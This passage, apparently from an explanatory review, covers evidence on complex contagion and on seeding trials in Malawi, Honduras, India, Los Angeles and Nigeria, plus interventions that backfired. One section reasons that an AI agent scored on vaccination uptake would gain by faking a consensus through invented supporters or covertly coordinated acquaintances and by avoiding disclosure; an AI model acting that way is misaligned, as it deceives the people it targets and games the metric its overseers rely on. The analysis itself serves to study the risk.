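| Complex | 67% | 85% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| Simple | 58% | 73% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Geographic | 53% | 73% | 7.6% | 8.8% |

(The percentages exclude the seeds. Those for the last three rows add the estimated effect to the benchmark figure, and year 3 covers 141 villages.)

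The complex pairs clearly beat the benchmark at getting adoption started, but their lead over it in the share of farmers adopting by year 3 is not statistically significant. The comparison with the simple pairs is the most relevant to complex contagion and also the least certain, because the complex pairs' lead is not statistically significant on any of the four measures.

The share of villages with at least one new adopter is more informative. In simulations of simple contagion, at least 85 per cent of villages had a new adopter by year 2, whoever the seeds were. The real figures were far lower. Simulations of complex contagion gave 70 per cent for the complex pairs, close to the actual 67, and less than half for the other three groups.

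Beaman and colleagues also compared farmers in similar network positions who differed in how many of their contacts had been picked for training. In the first year, farmers with ties to two seeds were 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting than farmers with no such tie. Farmers with a tie to one seed were only 0.2 points more likely. In the second year, two ties raised adoption by 3.9 points and one tie by 1.2, but the difference between those effects could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that complex contagion is hard to separate from other reasons why central pairs might do well. All four groups had two seeds, so the trial can't show whether a few extra random seeds would have done as well.

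News of pit planting spread much further than its use. By year 3, 39 per cent of farmers with no seed among their contacts or their contacts' contacts had heard of the technique, but only 4 per cent had adopted it.

### One friend or two

*Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) tested reinforcement more directly, using a marketing campaign on a mobile phone network of 48 million people. The campaign randomly encouraged either one or two of a person's friends to share a coupon for mobile data. Each coupon had its own code, so the researchers could see which ones people redeemed. Four codes leaked onto an online forum, and the researchers excluded the people who might have used them. The analysis covers about 2.5 million observations.

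Friends who redeem coupons may differ from friends who don't, so Lee and colleagues used the random encouragement to isolate the friends' effect. One friend who adopted raised a person's chance of adopting within a week by 1.0 percentage point. Two raised it by 6.0 points (standard error 1.2), compared with the roughly 2 points expected if each friend had acted independently. A simpler calculation that doesn't correct for differences between friends puts the two-friend rate at 3.8 times the one-friend rate, still well above double.

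This is the best evidence that reinforcement is real, but Lee and colleagues conclude that seeding pairs of friends is unlikely to beat random seeding when double exposure is rare. If each seed has a 10 per cent chance of adopting, both will adopt only 1 per cent of the time, and only 2.2 per cent of the people in the relevant groups had ties to both seeds.

Total adoption may also not reveal whether a behaviour needs reinforcement. In their simulations, a reinforced behaviour usually grew along the same kind of curve as a simple contagion, because few people have two adopting friends while adopters are scarce. An official who watched only the town's vaccination rate, $Y$, couldn't tell which kind of contagion was occurring.

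### When ties concentrate on hubs

A hub is only one source for each of its contacts, so they need other ties to hear from a second. Hsiao and Christakis argue that they lack those ties in networks where a few people hold most of the connections. They simulated networks of 100 people with an average of 7 ties each, in which each person adopted once 15 per cent of their contacts had, and seeded the ten best-connected people. Adoption reached 100 per cent in random networks but stopped at just over 50 per cent in hub-dominated networks with the same number of ties. The two kinds of network differed much less when the seeds were chosen at random.

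In further simulations, hubs became less likely to know one another as ties became more concentrated, which points away from clustering among hubs as the explanation. Seeding them produced a "wide but shallow spread" that reached many people on the edge of the network without reinforcing any of them. According to the regression that Hsiao and Christakis fitted to their simulations, concentration reduces the hubs' advantage over random seeds when the threshold is above about 12 per cent and increases it when the threshold is lower.

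The field evidence is much more limited. It reuses data from a 2015 trial in Honduras, covering 18 villages where the seeds were the best-connected residents. The seeds promoted chlorine for drinking water in nine villages and multivitamins in the other nine. Fewer people took up chlorine in villages where ties were more concentrated. For multivitamins, the relationship was flat or slightly positive, mainly because of one village. Hsiao and Christakis treat chlorine as the high-threshold product partly because fewer people adopted it, but people may simply have disliked the taste. With only nine villages per product, other differences between villages could also easily explain the pattern.

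This is consistent with the result from Malawi. The complex pairs there were central, but the researchers chose the two members of each pair together, from a part of the network where they had contacts in common. If ten hubs have separate audiences, nobody hears from more than one of them.

### The dispute over long ties

A long tie connects two people who have no contacts in common. In 1973 Granovetter argued that things spread further through long ties than through close friendships. Centola and Macy replied that this holds for simple contagions but can fail for complex ones, because people need to hear from several others and a long tie connects them to only one. A complex contagion spreads between groups through "wide bridges", where several people in one group know the same people in the other.

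Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, showed that a small change to the model reverses this conclusion. They started from the same ring, with many more people, and replaced each person's ties to the second-nearest neighbours with ties to random people, called long ties. If everyone strictly needs two sources, adoption now stalls. But if people with one adopting contact have a small chance, $q$, of adopting in each round, adoption spreads slowly along the ring and forms a long row of adopters. Eventually someone on the far side of the ring has long ties to two people in that row, adopts, and starts a new row there.

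On the original ring, the time to reach everyone grows in proportion to the population, $n$. On the rewired ring it grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n}/q$, so reaching four times as many people takes about twice as long. Random rewiring also sped up the spread in simulations on hundreds of real networks. The $\sqrt{n}/q$ result requires that $q$ be well above $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 per cent for a million people, and that adopters seldom change their minds. If they reconsider constantly, an early adopter with only one adopting contact is likely to drop out before a second contact adopts.

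*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) explains why both sides can be right. In its model, each exposure persuades with a low probability, $p_1$, until a person has met a threshold number of adopters, and with a higher probability, $p_2$, from then on. If the threshold is three and three neighbouring seeds have six contacts each, the seeds reach 14 people in the first round in a random network, all at the low rate. In a clustered ring they reach only 6, but the two nearest hear from all three seeds and so meet the threshold.

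Even under the most favourable conditions, clustered networks spread behaviour at least 5 per cent better in only 22 per cent of the combinations of $p_1$ and $p_2$ in which reinforcement doesn't reduce adoption. They did better mainly where $p_1$ was close to 0 and $p_2$ close to 1. Giving people more contacts, or letting adopters stay influential for longer, shrank that region further.

The coupon trial supports this middle position. Two friends had far more than twice the effect of one, but one friend still had an effect. People seem to respond to reinforcement without requiring it, at least for a cheap product. For a vaccine that people fear, $p_1$ might be much closer to zero, but none of these studies measured it.

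### The incentive to fake a consensus

None of this research involved an AI agent, so what follows is inference. Where reinforcement matters, an agent scored on $Y$ gains by surrounding a hesitant person with several voices that seem independent. It could do so honestly by seeding people who share many friends. This is difficult because, as Lee and colleagues noted, each real seed has to be persuaded first, and most won't be.

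Reinforcement increases the advantage of inventing supporters over persuading real people, because invented supporters always agree. Suppose the agent approaches two friends of a hesitant resident, and each has a 10 per cent chance of adopting. With the effects from the coupon trial, the resident's chance of adopting rises by $0.18 \times 1.0 + 0.01 \times 6.0 = 0.24$ percentage points on average. Two invented friends who always recommend the vaccine, and whom the resident trusts as much as real ones, would raise it by 6.0 points, or 25 times as much. If the second friend had no more effect than the first, the invented pair would raise it by only 10 times as much as the real pair.

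That level of trust is a generous assumption. The coupon trial involved people who already phoned or texted each other, and friends with more contacts in common had more influence. Separate trials are needed to test whether several AI voices influence people as several friends do. But the invented pair would break even with only 4 per cent of the real pair's influence. The agent could also work through people the resident already trusts, by prompting five real acquaintances to raise the subject in the same week without telling any of them about the others. Each might be sincere, but the resident would be wrong to count them as five independent judgements.

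An honest alternative is to help people decide as a group. *The Architecture of Social Networks and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Reich, 2026) models groups that can make joint decisions, such as neighbours who all agree to build latrines. In one example, two groups of four people have most of their ties inside their own group, and only the first group can decide jointly. If people adopt a behaviour once more than 70 per cent of their contacts have, the first group adopts it because its members act together. Replacing some ties within the groups with ties between them means that nobody adopts it. With a 30 per cent threshold, the same change raises the number of adopters from four to eight. An agent could use joint decisions openly by inviting a whole shift at the mill to discuss the vaccine and decide together.

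Complex contagion also limits some unintended effects. A behaviour that needs reinforcement tends to stop at the edge of a close-knit group, but news about it can spread further through a single long tie. If the town resembles the Malawian villages, talk about the agent's campaign will reach many people without changing their behaviour. A rumour that the vaccine is running out could reach the next town even if vaccination didn't spread there.

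Disclosure would remove much of the gain from a staged consensus. If all five acquaintances said that the same agent had prompted them, the resident could reasonably treat their advice as closer to one recommendation than five. An agent scored only on $Y$ therefore has a reason to avoid disclosure.

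## How much did choosing the right people help in field trials?

An agent can find well-connected seeds without mapping the town's network by picking residents at random, asking each to name some friends, and writing to one of those friends. Researchers have tested this method, called friendship-nomination targeting, and several alternatives in villages, schools and drop-in centres. The largest gain in a policy setting was about a quarter, and some methods made no detectable difference.

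### Why your friends have more friends than you

Friendship nomination relies on the "friendship paradox", which the sociologist Scott Feld described in 1991. On average, people's friends have more friends than they do. Suppose the hairdresser has four clients who know nobody else. Her degree is 4 and each client's is 1, for an average of 1.6. If an agent picks one of the five at random and asks them to name a friend, it has an 80% chance of picking a client, who can only name the hairdresser, and a 20% chance of picking the hairdresser, who will name a client. The average degree of the person named is therefore $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 1 = 3.4$.

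The same thing happens in any network where some friends differ in degree. Let $d_i$ be the degree of person $i$, and suppose that all $n$ people have at least one tie. The agent picks person $j$ with probability $1/n$, and $j$ then leads it to a given friend $i$ with probability $1/d_j$. Counting each tie in both directions, the average degree of the people named is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{ties }(i,j)}\left(\frac{d_i}{d_j}+\frac{d_j}{d_i}\right)$$

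A positive number and its reciprocal always add up to at least 2, so the total is at least twice the number of ties divided by $n$, which is the average degree.

Seeding the people with the most ties would raise the average further, but it requires a map of the network, and those people's audiences often overlap, as they did among the physicists. Friendship nomination starts from random people, so the seeds are more spread out.

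### Vitamins and chlorine

*Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* (Kim, Hwong and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of multivitamins and chlorine with 5,773 participants in 32 Honduran villages. The researchers believed it was the first experiment to use friendship nomination in a real intervention, and Hsiao and Christakis took their field data from it. For each product, the researchers randomly assigned nine villages to each of three ways of choosing seeds: random villagers, the villagers whom others named most often, and random friends of random villagers. The seeds made up 5 per cent of each village.

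Each seed received the product and four tickets to give to people in other households. Anyone who redeemed one of these tickets at a local shop got the product and four more tickets, so one seed could lead to at most $4 + 16 = 20$ redemptions.

| Seeds | Vitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
|---|---|---|
| Friends of random villagers | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Random villagers | 66.2% | 55.6% |
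| Villagers named most often | 61.0% | 55.9% |

For vitamins, nomination beat random choice by 8.1 percentage points, or 12 per cent. The villagers named most often did worse than randomly chosen ones, although 2.2 times as many people had named them. For chlorine, the choice of seeds made no detectable difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that vitamins were easy to use and already popular, whereas villagers knew chlorine mainly as a laundry product. Villagers may have needed reinforcement from several people before they would treat drinking water with it.

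Most of the gain came from the seeds' own contacts. Villagers redeemed vitamin tickets from nominated friends at 1.65 times the rate of those from random seeds. For the second wave of tickets, the ratio was 1.15, which could be due to chance, so the trial provides little evidence that nominated friends started longer cascades.

Even the first-step gain is less certain than it looks. Chin, Eckles and Ugander (2020), in *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks*, object that the statistical tests assume villagers decide independently, although the trial was about how they influence one another. The effective sample size might be as small as 32, the number of villages. Chance also made the methods less distinct. In three of the eight villages that used nomination for one product and random choice for the other, the random seeds were better connected than the nominated ones.

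### How many households are enough?

In the later Honduran trial of health education, Airoldi and Christakis also varied the share of households that received visits. They enrolled 24,702 people in 176 villages. In each village they treated 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of households, chosen either at random or by friendship nomination. Each combination of percentage and selection method had 11 villages. Two years after the first survey, they measured 117 outcomes in both treated and untreated households: 68 on knowledge, 44 on practices and 5 on attitudes.

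The education had a clear direct effect on only 33 of the 117 outcomes. The article gives conflicting counts of outcomes with a significant spillover to untreated households, 18 in one place and 49 in another.

Airoldi and Christakis estimated what share of households had to be treated under each method to match a fully treated village. Nomination required discernibly fewer households for 34 outcomes, with an average reduction of 7.4 per cent of the village's households. But health workers didn't complete all their visits. When the researchers counted a household as treated only if it had received at least 15 of the 22 visits, nomination did better on 93 outcomes, but the average reduction fell to 2.89 per cent, or about three households in a village of 100.

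For the effect on untreated households, Airoldi and Christakis report an average saving of 3.26 per cent across the 87 outcomes where nomination was more efficient, but 1.47 per cent across all 113 outcomes in that analysis. The first figure overstates nomination's typical benefit because it leaves out the outcomes where nomination did no better.

The article's figures don't support a general rule that treating a fifth of households is as good as treating all of them, although the result is popularly described that way. The article's first example is the belief that a woman should be at least 18 when she has her first child. In villages where nomination selected 32 per cent of households, 98.4 per cent of people held this belief, compared with 98.7 per cent in fully treated villages. Random choice did just as well with the same share of households. For the belief that fathers should go to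 prenatal appointments, nomination needed 32 per cent of households and random choice needed 39 per cent.

"As good as" is also a weak standard here, because Airoldi and Christakis looked for the share at which a partly treated village became statistically indistinguishable from a fully treated one. If the education had no effect, even an untreated village would pass that test. Partly treated villages came close to fully treated ones on 113 of the 117 outcomes, but the education clearly changed only 33. The test is harder to pass for outcomes that the education changed a lot. For example, 29.5 per cent of people in untreated villages knew that babies should have only breast milk for their first six months, compared with 50.7 per cent in fully treated villages.

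The trial provides better evidence than the ticket experiment that effects can spread beyond the seeds' own contacts. Of the 44 practices, 11 showed a spillover from treated households one tie away, and 10 showed a further spillover from households at least two ties away, such as friends of friends, though the effect shrank with distance. If each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about two of the 44 practices would show each kind of spillover by chance alone.

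Nomination had a larger advantage for outcomes that were easy to change, though the correlation was modest (0.20 across all outcomes and 0.44 for practices). This matches the difference between vitamins and chlorine. Airoldi and Christakis also cite a 2022 study by Marcus Alexander and colleagues, who reported that seeding algorithms can increase the adoption of iron-fortified salt, a public health intervention, in urban India.

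### Asking who spreads news

In friendship nomination, researchers ask people only who their friends are. In *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues asked villagers in India who would be good at spreading news, and called the people named "gossips".

The first trial covered 213 villages in the state of Karnataka. In each village, researchers told three or five households, the "seeds", that anyone who made a free call to a certain number would win cash or a mobile phone. Villages where the seeds were gossips produced 11.7 calls on average, compared with 8.1 for random seeds and 6.9 for respected elders. The regression estimate of the gossips' advantage over random seeds is 3.65 calls, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.19$). Some random seeds happened to be gossips too, and villages with at least one gossip seed produced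 3.8 more calls than villages with none ($p = 0.04$).

The researchers excluded one village, where a seed made posters and 106 people called, because they wanted to study word of mouth, not advertising. An agent scored on the number of calls would count that village as its greatest success.

The second trial was on childhood immunization in 521 villages in Haryana, where the government ran monthly vaccination camps. The researchers recruited up to six "ambassadors" per village and reminded them monthly by text and phone call to spread the word. When the ambassadors were chosen at random, 18.1 children came to a typical camp and received at least one vaccine. When the ambassadors were gossips, 4.9 more children did ($p = 0.05$), an increase of 27 per cent, although the article's abstract gives 22 per cent.

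Asking villagers to name people they trusted was less successful than asking for gossips. Trusted ambassadors brought in 1.8 more children than randomly chosen ones, and ambassadors who were both trusted and good at spreading news brought in 2.4 more. Neither figure is clearly different from zero or from the gossips' 4.9. There is no sign that looking for trusted people helped, even for a decision about a child's health.

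Villagers can identify good spreaders without knowing much about the network. In Karnataka, 47 per cent of people couldn't even guess whether two other villagers had a tie. Banerjee and colleagues offer an explanation based on counting. Let $w_{ij}$ be the chance that person $i$ passes a piece of news to person $j$, and suppose people talk about each piece of news for $T$ rounds. The table

$$H = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w^{t}$$

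lists how many times, on average, each person hears news that began with each other person. Adding up row $i$ gives the total number of times people hear $i$'s news, which is $i$'s diffusion centrality. Column $j$ lists whose news reaches $j$. Someone whose news travels far therefore turns up often in what other people hear, so villagers can name good spreaders just by noticing whom they keep hearing about.

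Diffusion centrality doesn't seem to fully explain the advantage of reaching a gossip. When the researchers mapped some of the Karnataka villages and accounted for centrality, the estimated advantage fell only a little, though it became less precise. The villagers may have known who was talkative or persuasive, or the maps may have been inaccurate. If the villagers did know more, an agent that asked residents for names could benefit from that knowledge, but an agent that inferred the town's network from a mailbox would miss it.

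### More people or better people?

The Haryana trial was part of a project in 3,116 villages that also tested reminders and financial incentives. Banerjee and other colleagues analyse the project in *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge*. In some villages, it texted reminders to a third of the families who had already brought a child to a camp, and in others to two thirds. That was about 34 or 68 families per village, all with a child who might need another vaccine. Reminders did not detectably increase attendance at either level, whereas six gossips did.

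Banerjee and colleagues see this as evidence against the argument by Akbarpour and colleagues that a few extra random seeds can replace careful choice. They suggest that a single message wasn't enough to change behaviour, that people may lose interest in immunization quickly, or both. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of careful choice, because the researchers recruited the ambassadors in person and asked them to tell others, while the families received only a text about their own child.

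The result weakens the case for an agent that writes to everybody. That case assumed that one message in ten would persuade its recipient. If the agent's messages work no better than the texts in Haryana, writing to all 400 unvaccinated residents may achieve less than getting six talkative people to promote vaccination.

### When friends did no better than strangers

Chin and colleagues found a way to test friendship nomination using experiments that had only tried random seeds. Some random sets of seeds happen to look like sets that nomination would have picked. To estimate what nomination would have achieved, they gave each village or school the weight

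$$\frac{\text{chance that nomination would pick its seeds}}{\text{chance that random choice would pick its seeds}}$$

and compared the weighted average outcome with the ordinary average.

They applied this to an experiment that marketed crop insurance in 150 Chinese villages, where 45 per cent of households bought it on average. Nomination would have lowered that figure by an estimated 4.4 percentage points. The more conservative of their two 95 per cent confidence intervals runs from a decrease of 9.1 points to an increase of 0.9. Because few random sets resembled nominated ones, the nomination estimate was only about as informative as data from 28 villages.

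Their other example is a trial by Elizabeth Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow in 56 New Jersey middle schools. In 28 of the schools, randomly chosen students joined a programme that encouraged them to take a public stand against bullying and other conflict. Paluck and colleagues reported in 2016 that conflict fell more in schools where more of these students were "social referents", meaning the tenth of students named by the most classmates.

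Nomination tends to find such students, so it should have helped, but Chin and colleagues estimated that it would have added about 0.10 conflict reports per student, compared with an average of 0.15. A test suited to the small number of schools gave $p = 0.08$. Only one school's seeds were more likely under nomination than under random choice, so the estimate depends heavily on that school.

Both reanalyses make it harder to assume that nomination works, though neither shows that it backfires. Chin and colleagues offer several explanations. The friends people name in a survey may not be the people who influence them on insurance or bullying. People with many friends may also be harder to persuade. And if a behaviour spreads only when the seed talks about it, its spread depends on how many people the seed talks to rather than how many name the seed.

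### An algorithm picks peer leaders

Homeless young people have a much higher risk of HIV than those with housing. Prevention programmes often train "peer leaders" to promote testing and condoms among people they know, and usually look for the most popular young people to fill this role. *Clinical Trial of an AI-Augmented Intervention for HIV Prevention in Youth* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues) and *A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV Among Youth* (Rice, Wilder and colleagues, 2021) describe a trial in Los Angeles in which an algorithm called CHANGE chose the peer leaders. *Algorithmic Social Intervention* (2018) describes the pilot of CHANGE as only the second field test of any influence-maximization algorithm.

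In an earlier pilot, Rice, Petering and colleagues (2016) trained 11 AI-selected leaders among 62 young people (*Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders*). The share with a recent HIV test rose from 58 to 82 per cent after a month and was 76 per cent after three, while condom use barely changed. The pilot had no comparison group, so it couldn't show what caused the rise.

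The first of CHANGE's three stages maps part of the network. CHANGE picks a random person and then a random friend of that person. Both name their friends, and the process repeats until about a fifth of the group has been questioned. This uses the friendship paradox to find out about well-connected people without questioning everyone.

CHANGE then chooses leaders using the independent cascade model. Nobody knew the probability that one young person would pass information to another, so it looks for a set of leaders that would do nearly as well as possible whatever that probability is.

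Finally, CHANGE adapts to who attends. The researchers trained leaders in groups of up to five and assumed that half of the people invited would come. After each session, CHANGE chose whom to invite next based on who had already attended. In the earlier nine-person network, for example, F adds little once A is a seed, but if A misses the training and G attends, F becomes the best person to invite next.

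The trial enrolled 713 people aged 16 to 24 at three drop-in centres. Each centre went through three versions of the study, six months apart and with mostly new clients each time. In one version CHANGE picked the leaders, in another the researchers picked the people with the most ties, and in the third there were no leaders. In the two versions with leaders, they made up about a fifth of the group. They had four hours of training and seven short weekly follow-up sessions.

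The clearest result concerned anal sex without a condom in the past month:

| Peer leaders | At the start | After 1 month | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by CHANGE | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| Most popular | 33% | 35% | 24% |
| None | 22% | 21% | 24% |

The CHANGE groups improved within a month. The popularity groups took three months to improve by about the same amount. A direct comparison at one month favours CHANGE (odds ratio 0.43, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.97), but the researchers made this comparison only after finding the main result.

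Rice and colleagues conclude that selecting leaders with CHANGE works better than selecting them by popularity. Their main evidence is that, compared with the groups without leaders, behaviour improved significantly when leaders were chosen with CHANGE (odds ratio 0.67, interval 0.46 to 0.95) but not when they were chosen by popularity (0.78, interval 0.52 to 1.15). The intervals overlap too much to establish a difference between the two methods over the full three months. The HIV testing results don't support either method. After three months, 83 per cent of people in the groups without leaders had had a recent test, compared with 75 per cent in the CHANGE groups and 74 per cent in the popularity groups.

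Even if targeting only produced results sooner, it would still be useful, because many homeless young people leave a centre within months. That would also match the simulations in which targeting mattered most when a message had only one or two rounds to spread.

The design doesn't rule out other explanations. The researchers didn't randomise, and they tested each method in only three networks. The groups also differed from the start, with 40 per cent of the CHANGE participants sleeping on the street compared with 26 per cent of the popularity participants. Fewer than 60 per cent of participants completed the final survey, and all the data on behaviour was self-reported.

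Rice and colleagues cite "notable failures" of earlier peer-leader programmes, including a trial of popular opinion leaders by the US National Institute of Mental Health's collaborative group, which reported null results in 2010. Some researchers blame such failures on messages that taught facts about health instead of trying to change social norms, while others blame the choice of leaders. A better selection algorithm would help only if the choice of leaders was the problem.

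CHANGE had a much narrower role than an AI agent would have. It produced the names of potential leaders, staff trained the leaders, and the leaders decided what to say. It was designed to maximize the number of people who would receive information, so it had no way to influence the content.

### A video against hate

A trial on the social network X in Nigeria tested whether an online message can affect people who never see it. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) studied 73,136 users who had engaged with ethnic hate speech. They grouped users who often mentioned one another into clusters, randomly assigned the clusters to treatment or control, and then switched 18 per cent of users to the other condition. For 20 weeks, treated users could receive 42-second video advertisements in which Nigerian celebrities promoted tolerance.

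Treated users posted 2.5 per cent less hate than the control group. Fewer than half of them received the video, and the researchers estimate a fall of 5.5 per cent for those who did. About three quarters of the effect lasted through the following four months. But treated users also posted 4.6 per cent less overall, so the video may have made them post less in general without making them more tolerant.

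The researchers found no spillover from treated participants to other participants. There was little opportunity for it because only 3.4 per cent of the accounts participants reposted were in the study, and about 78 per cent of the accounts they reposted changed from month to month.

An effect did appear around 400 "upstream" users, whose posts participants had often shared before the campaign. For each extra percentage point of an upstream user's audience that was in the treatment group, participants reposted that user's hate 2.9 per cent less. People outside the study, who never received the video, reposted it 2.1 per cent less. This second estimate is uncertain ($p = 0.075$), although a related measure, the number of people who stopped reposting the hate, is clearer ($p = 0.025$). The headline claim that hate reposts fell by more than half comes from scaling up the effect of a single percentage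 point.

Jahani and colleagues think the effect probably came through the platform's ranking system. When treated users stopped sharing an account's posts, X may have shown those posts to fewer people. If so, the influence reached people through an algorithm, without anyone persuading them.

### What would carry over to an online agent?

The table compares what each method added. The Nigerian trial tested a message rather than seed choice, and the rows for China and New Jersey are estimates of what nomination would have done.

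| Setting | Method | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 Honduran villages, vitamins | Friends of random people | Random people | 74% of tickets redeemed instead of 66% |
| 32 Honduran villages, chlorine | Friends of random people | Random people | None detected |
| 176 Honduran villages, health education | Friends of random households | Random households | 2.89% fewer households to treat, after accounting for delivery |
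| 213 Indian villages, raffle | Nominated gossips | Random people | 3.65 more calls per village ($p = 0.19$) |
| 521 Indian villages, immunization | Nominated gossips | Random people | 4.9 more children per camp ($p = 0.05$) |
| 150 Chinese villages, insurance | Friends of random people | Random people | 4.4 points *lower* take-up, uncertain |
| 28 New Jersey schools, conflict | Friends of random students | Random students | 0.10 *more* reports per student, uncertain |
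| Los Angeles drop-in centres, HIV | CHANGE algorithm | Most popular people | Faster change, similar after 3 months |
| X in Nigeria, hate speech | Celebrity video | No video | 2.5% fewer hateful posts |

The mixed results from Malawi fit the same pattern.

Applying these figures to an AI agent is an inference, and an agent's situation differs from the trials in several important ways. The trials that compared selection methods held the number of seeds roughly constant, because visits and training cost money. In the vitamin trial, nine random seeds would have matched eight nominated friends if extra seeds worked as well as the first ones, and an agent can add a ninth seed cheaply. In the invented town, a gain like the one in Haryana would raise spillover vaccinations from 25 to about 32.

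People in the trials also had reasons to cooperate that an AI agent might not be able to give them. The seeds met a researcher or health worker in person, and some received free products or payment. More than 80 per cent of the people invited to be ambassadors in Haryana agreed. Residents may be less willing to give an unfamiliar AI agent their friends' names, and nomination depends on those names.

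Choosing the right people to seed may help less in online networks. The villages in Honduras were isolated, and their residents saw the same neighbours for years. On X, the accounts that people reposted changed so quickly that influence between participants had little time to build up. An agent working through a parents' mailing list would face conditions closer to those in the villages. On a large platform, its most important intermediary might be the ranking system, which it could not recruit by asking people to name a friend.

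## What went wrong when people intervened through networks?

Most of the disappointing trials described so far made little difference, but a programme that works through social ties can also leave some people worse off. It can strengthen the wrong behaviour, lead people to choose different friends, weaken the network, discourage people from talking, or keep changing opinions after the planners have stopped measuring them. Researchers have documented each of these effects, usually because they measured something besides the outcome the programme was meant to improve.

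### Friends who use drugs

Towards No Drug Abuse is a drug prevention course for high schools. Valente and colleagues thought it would work better if students led it. In their funding application, archived on Grantome, they proposed "harnessing the power of peer influence".

*When Interventions Harm* (Thomas Dishion, Joan McCord and François Poulin, 1999) reported two controlled experiments in which group programmes for high-risk young people increased the problems they were meant to prevent. The paper also described "deviancy training", in which teenagers encourage one another's bad behaviour, for example by laughing at stories about breaking rules.

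In *Peer Acceleration*, Valente, Ritt-Olson and colleagues (2007) wanted to use peer influence without causing this harm. Their trial covered 541 students, with an average age of 16, in 75 classes at 14 alternative high schools. The researchers randomly assigned classes to the ordinary course, the peer-led version or a control group. About a year later, they asked students whether they had used tobacco, alcohol, marijuana or cocaine in the past month.

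The peer-led course reduced drug use overall, but students whose friends in the class used drugs were more likely to increase their own use. Valente and colleagues conclude that the course can speed up existing peer influence, whether toward drug use or away from it. The researchers randomly assigned classes but not friends, so something else about these students might explain why the course affected them differently.

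The researchers could detect the harm only because they had data on the drug use of each student's classroom friends. Suppose drug use falls by 10 percentage points among 80 students and rises by 15 points among the other 20. The average still falls by 5 points. An agent scored on that average would count the course as a success and might extend it to classes where most students have friends who use drugs.

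### Cadets who chose their own study partners

The US Air Force Academy puts first-year cadets in squadrons of about 30. Squadron members live in adjacent rooms, eat and study together, and have few chances to mix with first-years from other squadrons. Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy*, tested whether a planner could raise grades just by changing who was in which squadron. The academy's leaders wanted to help the weakest third of cadets, because about a fifth of all cadets were on academic probation.

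For years the academy had assigned cadets at random, so some squadrons happened to have more strong students than others. Records from six classes showed that weak students earned better grades when more of their squadron had verbal scores in the top quarter on the SAT, a college entrance test. If $h$ is the share of such peers, the estimated effect on a weak student's grade average was

$$0.464 \times (\text{change in } h)$$

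Raising $h$ from 28 to 38 per cent should therefore raise the average by about 0.05 points.

An algorithm then assigned half of the cadets who entered in 2007 and 2008 to squadrons. It tried to maximize the lowest $h$ among the weak students by putting cadets of middling ability in their own squadrons and making up other squadrons of roughly 15 of the weakest cadets and 15 of the strongest. The academy assigned the other half at random, as usual.

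| Cadets, by predicted grades | Predicted effect on grade average | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Highest third | +0.003 | −0.012 |
| All | +0.015 | +0.001 |

The fall in the lowest third is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard ($p = 0.055$), but it clearly differs from the predicted rise. When the researchers simulated the experiment assuming their model was right, only 39 of 1,000 runs produced any fall.

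To find out what had happened, Carrell and colleagues asked cadets to name up to five people they had studied with in their first year and up to five friends. In the designed squadrons, the share of weak cadets' study partners who were also weak was 17.1 percentage points higher than in the random squadrons. Of that gap, 12.5 points would have appeared even if cadets had picked partners at random, because the designed squadrons put more weak cadets together. The remaining 4.6 points suggest that weak cadets sought one another out. Only about a quarter of cadets gave usable answers, although a partial list of roommates suggests the same thing. Carrell and colleagues also can't rule out that weak cadets did worse because they were separated from middling ones.

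Studying the old records more closely would not have helped the planners foresee the failure. By chance, some earlier squadrons had also been split between strong and weak cadets, and the weak cadets in them had generally done slightly better than average. The old relationship also held among the cadets who were randomly assigned during the experiment, so the model failed only in the squadrons that the planners used it to design.

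An AI agent that learns from past data who influences whom could make the same mistake, because its interventions may change who listens to whom. If it were scored on the average grade of all cadets, which changed by only 0.001 points, it would not be able to tell from its score that the weakest cadets had done worse.

### Fewer ties after microfinance

Weak cadets in the designed squadrons still had study partners, even if they weren't the ones the planners intended. A programme can also leave people with fewer ties, even people who never took part. In *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2023) report that this happened in two parts of India after lenders began offering microfinance, or small loans to poor households. The lenders weren't trying to change anyone's social network.

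In Karnataka, a lender planned to enter 75 villages but reached only 43 before a series of crises stopped its expansion. Researchers mapped the villages' networks in 2006 and 2012, asking about 12 kinds of interaction, such as visiting, borrowing rice, giving advice and praying together. In the villages the lender entered, the chance that any two households had a tie fell by 11 per cent compared with the villages it never reached ($p = 0.077$).

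The lender chose which villages to enter, so other differences between the villages might explain the fall. Evidence from the city of Hyderabad doesn't have this weakness, because another lender entered 52 of 104 neighbourhoods, chosen at random, and the rest two years later. In 2012, two years after all the lending had stopped, households in the early neighbourhoods were an estimated 22 per cent less likely to have ties with one another ($p = 0.062$). That estimate is less direct, because the researchers had no full map of the network and inferred it from survey questions such as how many households with five or more children a person knew. Neither result is conclusive alone, but together they are stronger evidence.

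More surprisingly, households that were unlikely to borrow lost ties to each other. The researchers used household characteristics to predict which households would borrow. They reasoned that ties between two unlikely borrowers should, if anything, grow stronger, since those households still needed each other for loans. But in Karnataka, existing ties between unlikely borrowers were 5.8 percentage points less likely to survive in villages with microfinance ($p = 0.002$). In both places, these ties declined at least as much as ties involving likely borrowers.

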